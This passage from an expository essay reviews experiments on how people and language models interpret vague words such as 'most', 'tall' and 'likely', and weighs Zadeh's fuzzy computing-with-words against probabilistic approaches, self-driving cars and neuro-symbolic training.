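Imprecise perception can also produce a smooth curve, even when the person answering has a sharp cutoff for "most". In a 2009 experiment, twelve adults saw yellow and blue dots for a fifth of a second at a time and said whether most of them were yellow. They did worse as the two numbers got closer, as we would expect if they were using a rough sense of number. According to the model that fitted the results, someone with this rough sense for whom one extra yellow dot is enough for "most" would answer correctly about 93 percent of the time with 16 yellow dots and 8 blue ones, but only about 60 percent of the time with 10 and 9.

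In *On the grammar and processing of proportional quantifiers*, Hackl (2009) had twenty students hear "Most of the dots are blue" or "More than half of the dots are blue", then uncover 10 to 12 dots a few at a time, which let them count. The students were about as accurate with "most" as with "more than half", even though a single dot separated the true cases from the false ones. So they apparently accepted "most" for 6 dots out of 11, a proportion with a grade of only 0.15 on the standard curve.

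The students did get through the first four screens faster with "most". Hackl proposes that "most" leads people to keep track of which colour is ahead, while "more than half" leads them to compare a count with half the total. His explanation concerns how people check the sentence, which may depend on the task. Register, Mollica and Piantadosi, in *Semantic verification is flexible and sensitive to context*, argue that it does, and Kotek and Sudo also think task demands limit what such experiments can show.

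### "Most" in print

Writers use the two phrases differently. Solt (2010), in *Vagueness in Quantity*, points out that 50.7 percent of the US population was female in 2008. "More than half of the US population is female" is a natural way to report this, but "most of the US population is female" sounds wrong. In a collection of over 400 million words of American English, Solt found that writers rarely use "most" for shares between 50 and 55 percent. Its use peaks at 80 to 85 percent, according to Denić and Szymanik, in *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?*

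Writers also mentioned a data source in 28 of 35 passages with "more than half", but in only 111 of 600 with "most". Solt suggests that "more than half" compares numbers, whereas "most" compares the groups themselves and can be based on a rough impression.

These figures show when writers choose "most", not when it is true. Speakers avoid "most" when they could say "all", and writers may similarly prefer "more than half" for 52 percent and "almost all" for 99 percent.

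### Where "most" begins

Denić and Szymanik tested when people accept "most" as true. They typically told participants that an exact percentage of the birlers are enciad, then asked whether "Most of the birlers are enciad" was true. They used invented words to keep expectations about real groups from affecting the answers. Each person's threshold was the percentage at which their answers switched.

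Some questions contained a negation, to test whether "most" literally means "more than half" and listeners merely add "by a clear margin". Listeners don't usually make such additions after "it is not the case that", because the additions would weaken the claim. For example, "It is not the case that more than 75 percent are enciad" is a weaker claim than the same sentence with "50 percent" in place of "75 percent".

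| Experiment | Sentence | "More than half" | "Most" | Spread for "most" (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 165 people | Plain | 48.4% | 51.7% | 7.2 points |
| First, 165 people | "It is not the case that …" | 47.3% | 51.0% | 8.9 points |
| Second, 235 people | "Each boy …" | 48.7% | 55.9% | 9.4 points |
| Second, 235 people | "No boy …" | 48.6% | 54.8% | 14.3 points |

(A person with a threshold of exactly 50 percent would score 49 here because of which percentages the experiments used.)

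The gap between the phrases remained under negation, so Denić and Szymanik conclude that the phrases differ in meaning. The gap is small, though, and people disagreed far more about "most" than about "more than half". The standard deviation for "more than half" was never above 4.4 points. Some researchers still think the two phrases have the same meaning. *'Most' vs 'More Than Half'* (2021) attributes the difference to the other expressions a speaker could have used.

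### Sharp people or gradual people

*Most quantifiers have many meanings* (Ramotowska, Haaf and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating the two sources of a smooth curve. Seventy-one people each judged 250 sentences, 50 for each of five expressions, against exact percentages. For each person and expression, the model estimates a threshold, how gradually the answers change around it, and how often the person makes a mistake.

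| Expression | Average threshold | Disagreement between people (standard deviation) | Width of one person's change from "false" to "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 50.1% | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Most | 52.9% | 5.6 points | 4 points |
| Many | 43.9% | 9.4 points | 8 points |

The last column, calculated from the average estimates, gives the range over which the chance of answering "true" rises from 10 to 90 percent, leaving out mistakes. For "most" this range is about 4 percentage points wide, while the standard curve rises from 0 to 1 over 30 points. If we treat the two sources of spread as independent and add their variances, disagreement between people accounts for about nine tenths of the spread in the group's answers about "most".

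I wouldn't rely on the exact fraction. With 50 questions spread over the whole scale, each person saw only about two percentages in any 4-point range, and Ramotowska and colleagues suspect that their model can't fully separate the three quantities. But Denić and Szymanik's data point the same way. For 80 of the 165 people in their first experiment, the usual curve could not be fitted, because the percentages they accepted and the ones they rejected hardly overlapped. (Some of these people had judged "more than half", where we would expect this.)

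An individual's threshold for "most" is not perfectly sharp either. In both of Denić and Szymanik's experiments, a person's inconsistent answers clustered around their own threshold more for "most" than for "more than half". Everyone saw exact percentages, so poor counting can't explain this.

People also disagreed more about "many" than about "most". Fifty-five of the 71 people were in two groups whose thresholds for "most" averaged about 51 percent. The threshold averaged 62 percent in a group of ten and 56 percent in a group of six. For "many", it ranged from 21.5 percent in one group to 53.7 percent in another. People in the group of six typically counted a share of 30 percent as both "many" and "few", much as some people accept "tall and not tall".

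Ramotowska and colleagues think these differences are hard to reconcile with two-valued meanings. That seems too strong, because a two-valued theory can give each speaker a different threshold, just as it can let the context set one. It has more trouble explaining why the same person answers "true" and "false" to nearly the same question, but for "most" that happens only within a narrow range.

### The same people two weeks later

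In *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*, Sarafoglou, Haaf and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the answers of 63 people who had done such a test twice, about two weeks apart. The average threshold for "most" rose only from 50 to 51 percent, and people with high thresholds the first time mostly had high ones the second time (a correlation of 0.92). Sarafoglou and colleagues nevertheless report overwhelming evidence that meanings change over time. They compared a model that allows changes with one in which every threshold, degree of vagueness and error rate stays exactly the same, so even small shifts count against stability.

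Their result also shows how much a threshold depends on the method. Ramotowska's earlier analysis of the same experiment, which also used response times, put the threshold for "most" at about 65 percent, the midpoint of the standard curve.

In a new experiment, 178 people judged the same expressions once against written percentages and once against pictures of 432 dots. With pictures, the threshold fell from 51 to 42 percent for "most" and from 50 to 39 percent for "more than half". Presumably nobody thinks 40 percent is more than half, so people must have misjudged the proportions in the pictures. With pictures, answers also changed about equally gradually across percentages for all five expressions. Experiments with pictures are therefore a poor guide to how vague a word is.

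A fuzzy logician can object that all these tests force people to answer "true" or "false". On the standard curve, 53 percent is "most" to degree 0.1. Someone who marks a sentence "true" as soon as it is slightly true would show a sharp threshold near 53 percent, even if "most" kept getting truer for them up to 80 percent. The experiments can't rule this out, but then the curve above 53 percent needs other evidence, such as ratings or how people use the word.

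The answer to the Swedes problem depends on which evidence we use. Excluding mistakes, the typical person in the new experiment accepted "most" nine times out of ten once the written percentage reached about 56. If we use this as the curve for "most" and assume that no one is shorter than 150 cm, an average height of 169.6 cm has a possibility of 0.9, compared with 0.2 on the standard curve. A Bayesian who wants a best estimate needs to know which shares speakers usually have in mind, so Solt's peak of 80 to 85 percent is more relevant. With that peak, maximum entropy gives an average between 183 and 188 cm.

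### "Likely" and "usually"

The best evidence that a word can have a graded meaning for one person comes from words for likelihood. In 1986, Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and colleagues showed people pairs of spinners whose coloured areas represented probabilities. People judged which probability a word such as "likely" or "doubtful" described better, and by how much. The researchers used these comparisons to work out a membership curve for each person and word.

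The curves predicted the same people's answers in a second task, in which participants saw one probability and judged which of two words described it better. Zadeh's invented curves were never tested this way. Individual differences were large but stable, so an average curve would have described few participants well.

This supports Zadeh's claim that a word can fit one probability better than another for a single speaker. It doesn't show that the fit is a degree of truth, since a true description can still be a poor one. The researchers asked people for degrees, whereas in the experiments on "most", people answered "true" or "false". This difference may explain some of the contrast between gradual "likely" and fairly sharp "most".

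Later work confirmed that people interpret such words differently. In a 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues, people in 25 samples from 24 countries read sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel defines "likely" as a probability above 66 percent and "very likely" as one above 90 percent. Readers in every sample tended to give figures closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, but their answers matched the definitions better when the sentences included the numerical ranges.

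There is less evidence about "usually", but Wallsten and colleagues found that people take words for probability and frequency to mean higher numbers when the event is common. If this holds for "usually", "Robert usually returns at about 6 pm" and "Robert usually forgets his keys" may need different curves, and Zadeh's use of one curve for "usually" and "most" is only a convenience.

### "Tall" and the comparison class

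Hardly any published curve for "tall" distinguishes people who apply the word by degrees from people who use a sharp cutoff. The survey behind Rajati's curves recorded how 48 people differed from one another, and Alxatib and Pelletier used pictures of five men. There is better evidence that the curve shifts with the group used for comparison, even for young children.

In 2008, David Barner and Jesse Snedeker showed four-year-olds nine unfamiliar objects called "pimwits", from one to nine inches high, and asked for the tall ones. When the researchers added four taller pimwits, the children's choices shifted upwards. The choices stayed the same when the added objects looked different and had another name, but shifted again when those different-looking objects were also called "pimwits". So the children compared each object only with others of the same name.

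Adults disagree even when they see the same figures. Steven Verheyen and colleagues found in 2018 that taller people set a higher threshold for calling someone tall. A group's smooth curve for "tall" may therefore partly reflect the heights of the people surveyed, and basketball players would produce a different curve from jockeys.

### Drawing conclusions from "most"

How people reason with "most" is a separate question from what they mean by it. When Zadeh chains two premises with "most", the conclusion weakens to "most times most", which could be less than half. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford proposed in 1999 that people follow a simpler rule and give the conclusion the same quantifier as the less informative premise, so two "most" premises lead to a conclusion with "most".

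Their two experiments with "most" and "few" supported the theory's predictions. If people do follow this rule, they reach a stronger conclusion than Zadeh's method allows, and repeating the rule would never weaken "most". But syllogism experiments usually omit the condition that the first group includes everyone in the middle group. Zadeh's inference fails without it, as in the example of the jockeys, so the experiments test a harder problem than Zadeh's.

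In one standard problem in default reasoning, blocks A and B are heavy, heavy blocks are normally on the table, and A is not on the table. Default logic concludes that B is on the table, because nothing we know makes B an exception. Renée Elio and Jeff Pelletier found in the 1990s that people are less willing to draw such a conclusion when the object resembles the known exception. Default logic doesn't account for this caution, but the caution makes sense if we treat A as evidence about similar blocks.

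No one seems to have given people Zadeh's own problems or compared their estimates with the fuzzy and maximum-entropy answers. We could easily do this by telling one group that adults on an island are between 150 and 200 cm in height and that most of them are tall, then asking for the average height. A second group would hear the same with an upper limit of 220 cm. If people's reasoning matches the maximum-entropy method, with "most" as 0.75, the second group's estimates should be more than 6 cm higher on average. In Zadeh's solution, the lowest plausible average should be the same for both groups, so we would also have to ask people which averages they could rule out.

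## What machines that handle such sentences show

In 1999, Zadeh contrasted the successes of science with its "conspicuous underachievements and outright failures", most of which concerned machines. Nobody could automate driving in heavy traffic, translate by machine at the level of a human interpreter, or write a program that summarized non-trivial stories. Nor could anyone build robots as agile as animals, model economies well, or make machines that could compete with children at a wide range of tasks. Zadeh thought the failures were concentrated in tasks that depended on perceptions instead of measurements, and he offered computing with words as the missing method.

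Zadeh's strongest claim was that numerical computing cannot solve some problems at all, such as driving in city traffic. He gave this as one of his four reasons for computing with words.

### Driving in traffic

Cars now drive themselves in city traffic. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had opened its service in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it gave 1.53 million driverless rides that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Over 270 million miles, Waymo says, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

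The cars still have trouble in unusual situations. In November 2026, California barred them from freeways after three drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused its freeway rides everywhere. The company then recalled all 4,488 vehicles, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Remote staff help the cars about four times per 100 rides, according to Hubbard's California figures.

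Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how its self-driving system works. One neural network combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and picks out objects. A second network, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third component predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, and a separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. Much of the training takes place in simulation, where the driving model receives rewards and penalties for its actions.

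The self-driving car industry began with separate hand-designed modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), fewer, larger models work better because the data then determine what is relevant, "rather than brittle human priors". A fuzzy rule such as "if the car ahead is close, brake hard" would be such a prior.

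These cars also measure far more than a human driver does. Lidar records shapes to the millimetre, and the cars carry detailed maps. They use numerical computing for everything from sensor readings to steering, so Zadeh was wrong to think that it could not solve the problem. He had better grounds for saying that people do such things without explicit definitions. The network also learned to recognize pedestrians from examples, without being given a definition of "pedestrian".

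### Interpreting and summarizing

Machine interpreters match good human interpreters on some kinds of speech. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, compared five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all working from English into Chinese as the speaker talked. The sources were a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, and an unscripted interview. Two experts tallied the errors, counting five minor errors as one major one.

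| Source | Errors by the best system | People it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared speech, first part | 7.0 | 22 of 26 |
| Prepared speech, second part | 7.0 | 21 of 26 |
| Interview, first part | 14.4 | 3 of 26 |
| Interview, second part | 14.4 | 10 of 26 |

In the first part of the interview, the three best systems averaged 11 major errors of meaning or logic. The four people with the closest total scores averaged about six, but they left more out. Most commercial systems turn speech into text and then translate the text with a neural network trained on examples. Speech recognition mistakes explained only 18 percent of the major errors by the system that did best on that part, so most came from getting the speaker's meaning wrong. Ding tested versions from February 2026, and newer ones may do better.

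Programs can now summarize whole novels. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, had nine language models summarize 150 novels and matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. Wikipedia's human-written summaries skipped 22 percent of chapters, and GPT-5.4's skipped 17 percent. Most models gave more weight to endings than people did. The models may have known these old novels from their training, but they evidently used the text, since they skipped 27 percent of chapters when they had it and 42 percent when they had only the title and author. Models still invent details, and *LongNovel* (2026) offers a test for detecting these in summaries of long books.

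Zadeh's remaining items are harder to judge because he set no standard for them, although machines have clearly overtaken children on most written tasks.

### Laskey's forecast

In September 2001, Laskey told Zadeh she doubted that intelligent reasoning would turn out to depend on t-norms, the family of rules for "and" that includes min and multiplication. They looked to her like "epicycles", the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to keep their theory of the planets working. She expected "the big payoff" to come instead from learning how a brain or computer gets from a mass of pixels to a statement such as "that is a roughly circular shaped blob". She thought it would then become obvious how to reason with such statements.

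This was a much better forecast for driving than Zadeh's. The gains came from learning to identify objects and make predictions from sensor readings, and Waymo mentions no fuzzy rules applied to sentences in its descriptions.

Language models fit Laskey's forecast less well. They learned mainly from text, information that people had already put into words, and became good at reasoning with it before anyone had a full theory of how the brain turns sensations into sentences. Laskey had suspected that reasoning directly with linguistic statements was a dead end. She also expected understanding to come first, but engineers built these systems without understanding much of what goes on inside them.

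Laskey's forecast about hardware was wrong. She thought it "quite likely" that classical computing would prove inadequate, and that a new theory of computing would need to include quantum randomness and non-locality (correlations between distant particles that no classical theory of local causes can explain) from the start. Self-driving cars, machine interpreters and language models all run on ordinary digital chips. A standard quantum computer would solve some problems faster, but it can compute only what an ordinary computer could also compute, given enough time and memory.

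Zadeh deserves some credit too, because he promoted neural networks alongside fuzzy logic under the name "soft computing" and suggested using them on the Swedes problem. But his 1999 programme required someone to translate sentences into explicit fuzzy constraints first, and machines met many of the requirements on his list without that step.

### Predicting words and reasoning about Swedes

Laskey also thought probability and decision theory would probably be adequate for the job. The success of language models may look like proof of this, since in their basic training they learn to assign probabilities to the next word.

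Suppose the training text contains "Most adult Swedes are tall". Given the words up to "are", the model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "tall", so a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61, and 0.4 gives 0.92. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce such penalties over a huge amount of text. As with squared errors, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

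But these are frequencies of words. The 0.2 reflects how often writers continue the sentence with "tall", whereas the share of Swedish men who are tall on the standard curve is 0.77. The model could predict the word perfectly without estimating heights. Later training rewards helpful or correct answers, but it doesn't require the model to reach them by Bayesian calculation.

We therefore learn little from a good answer to Zadeh's question about the theory behind it. A model might reproduce Sweden's published average height, repeat something from the many papers on the problem, or write a short program that either applies maximum entropy or searches for the best-fitting population, as Zadeh wanted. We would learn more by giving the model the island experiment already proposed for people.

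Language models show that a machine can use "most" and "tall" competently without anyone drawing a membership curve or choosing a prior for either word. This counts against Zadeh's view that such machines needed his method. It also gives Bayesians only limited support, because they too expected to have to specify a model of the situation first.

### What language models mean by vague words

The first tests of language models were discouraging. In 2023, researchers found that models estimated the percentage a quantifier conveys better with a method called PRESQUE, which treats the word as a speaker's choice among alternatives, much as Lassiter and Goodman's listener does. FRoG, a 2024 test, replaced exact percentages in arithmetic problems with quantifiers, and larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. The same year, Belém and colleagues found that models interpreted "likely" and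 similar words as meaning a higher probability in statements they judged true than in those they judged false. People do this too, but much less.

Newer models match human usage closely when the words stand alone. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the words in the same order as people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People's answers for this word clustered near 0 and near 50, so their average describes few of them well.

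If two opposite words divided the scale evenly, their numbers would add up to 100. The models came closer to this than people did.

| Pair | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible, certain | 98 | 100 |
| Very unlikely, very likely | 93 | 96 |
| Improbable, probable | 84 | 91 |
| Unlikely, likely | 85 | 96 |

Most of the models gave "unlikely" a higher probability than people do, so a patient who reads a model's statement that side effects are unlikely may assume the risk is lower than the probability the model gives the word.

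Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. The small model Mistral-7B was off by 27 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

The probability a model gives for a word when asked can differ from the probability its use of the word implies. If it labels 100 answers "likely" and 90 are right, its "likely" means 0.9 in practice. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, estimated such values from how often the models' answers were correct. They first tried the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions. These predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight tests of two older models, but worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. Values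 fitted to each model predicted correctness better.

Researchers have studied quantifiers less than words for likelihood, and *VAQUUM* (2025) points out that most tests with pictures use sharp expressions such as "more than half". It compared models with human ratings on vague quantifiers such as "a few" and "many". Like people, the models were influenced by how many objects the picture showed, but their results were inconsistent between producing a quantifier and judging one. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models differ clearly from people, for example in the range of proportions for which they use each quantifier. A model that uses "most" fluently may therefore still not share the human threshold, which is just over half for written percentages.

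### Letting a language model write the program

Someone who wants to know which theory a machine is using can make it write the theory down. Wong and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, had a language model translate sentences into a probabilistic program, a program that makes random choices to describe how a situation might have come about. Separate software then works out what follows from it. For "Most adults on the island are tall; what is their average height?", the program might do this:

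1. Draw an average height between 160 and 180 cm.
2. Draw a cut-off for "tall" between 165 and 185 cm.
3. Give the islanders heights that follow a bell curve around the average.
4. Keep the result only if more than half of the islanders reach the cut-off.

The program keeps about 2,800 of 10,000 runs, and the average height in those is 175 cm. A listener with an uncertain cut-off reached the same answer earlier, under the same assumptions.

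Each new sentence adds a condition. If we also learn that a person of 175 cm doesn't count as tall on the island, the program discards every run with a cut-off of 175 cm or less, and the estimate rises to 178.3 cm. A language model could reach the same conclusion directly, but we can read each step of the program and object to it. For example, someone who thinks that "most" means at least 80 percent can change the last line of the original program. With a standard deviation of 6.8 cm, this raises the estimate from 175 cm to about 177 cm.

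This automates the step that the builders of perceptual computers and other word-based systems did by hand. Translation is now the difficult part, because the language model chooses the prior and the meaning of "most", and it may choose badly. Wong and colleagues left open how to handle more complex language and how to build such programs automatically for new subjects. In a 2025 follow-up, Wong and others had the language model also build the background model for stories about sporting contests. The combined system matched people's judgements better than the language model alone.

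The translation step is no reason to prefer probability. A language model could just as well translate the sentence into one of Zadeh's constraints and pass it to a program that searches for the best-fitting population. The program would return a possibility curve instead of a single estimate.

### Fuzzy operators in neural networks

Fuzzy logic is useful in some systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. Suppose a network labels pictures of single animals, and we want it to learn that no picture shows both a cat and a dog. For one picture it gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.6. A two-valued rule would show only that these outputs violate it. To train the network, we need to know which way to move each number and by how much, so the rule must produce a value that changes gradually.

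Fuzzy versions of "and" can measure how well a neural network obeys the rule that nothing is both a cat and a dog. The Łukasiewicz version adds the network's values for "cat" and "dog" and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. The lower the result, the better the network obeys the rule.

| Version of "and" | For 0.8 and 0.6 | For 0.5 and 0.4 | What training lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min | 0.6 | 0.4 | Only the smaller number |
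| Product | 0.48 | 0.2 | Both numbers |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.4 | 0 | Both, but neither once they add up to 1 or less |

The choice of fuzzy operator matters a good deal for learning. In a 2022 analysis, Emile van Krieken, Erman Acar and Frank van Harmelen found that several of the most common ones are poorly suited to this kind of training.

Logic Tensor Networks, a well-known system of this type, treats "all" as an adjustable average. With one setting, "all of them are tall" gets 0.72 for the ten Swedes in the worked example, the same as the sigma-count's share. A stricter setting averages the squares of each person's shortfall from 1, takes the square root, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0.60. The strictest setting gives 0.15, the grade of the shortest person. Engineers pick the setting that trains best, so these numbers are not evidence about what "all" means.

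Probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog instead treat 0.8 as the probability that the picture shows a cat. To find the probability of a rule, they add up the probabilities of all the situations in which it holds. If "cat" and "dog" are independent, the probability of both is 0.48, the same as the fuzzy product. The results differ when a fact appears twice. "Cat or not cat" has probability 1, but the max rule gives it 0.8, and the "or" rule usually paired with the product rule gives it 0.84. Training on that sentence would push a fuzzy network's value for "cat" closer to 0 or 1, although the sentence contains no information about the picture. Two classically equivalent ways of writing a rule can also train the network differently, which is a practical form of Elkan's objection.

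Fuzzy operators need less computation than probabilistic systems because the computer applies each operator once. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways. Probabilistic systems have methods to avoid listing every combination, but the computation can still grow quickly when the rules are complicated.

A score of 0.8 for "this animal is a cat" measures uncertainty, not partial truth, because the animal either is a cat or isn't. Engineers who apply fuzzy logic to such scores are borrowing its formulas because the formulas are smooth and fast to compute.
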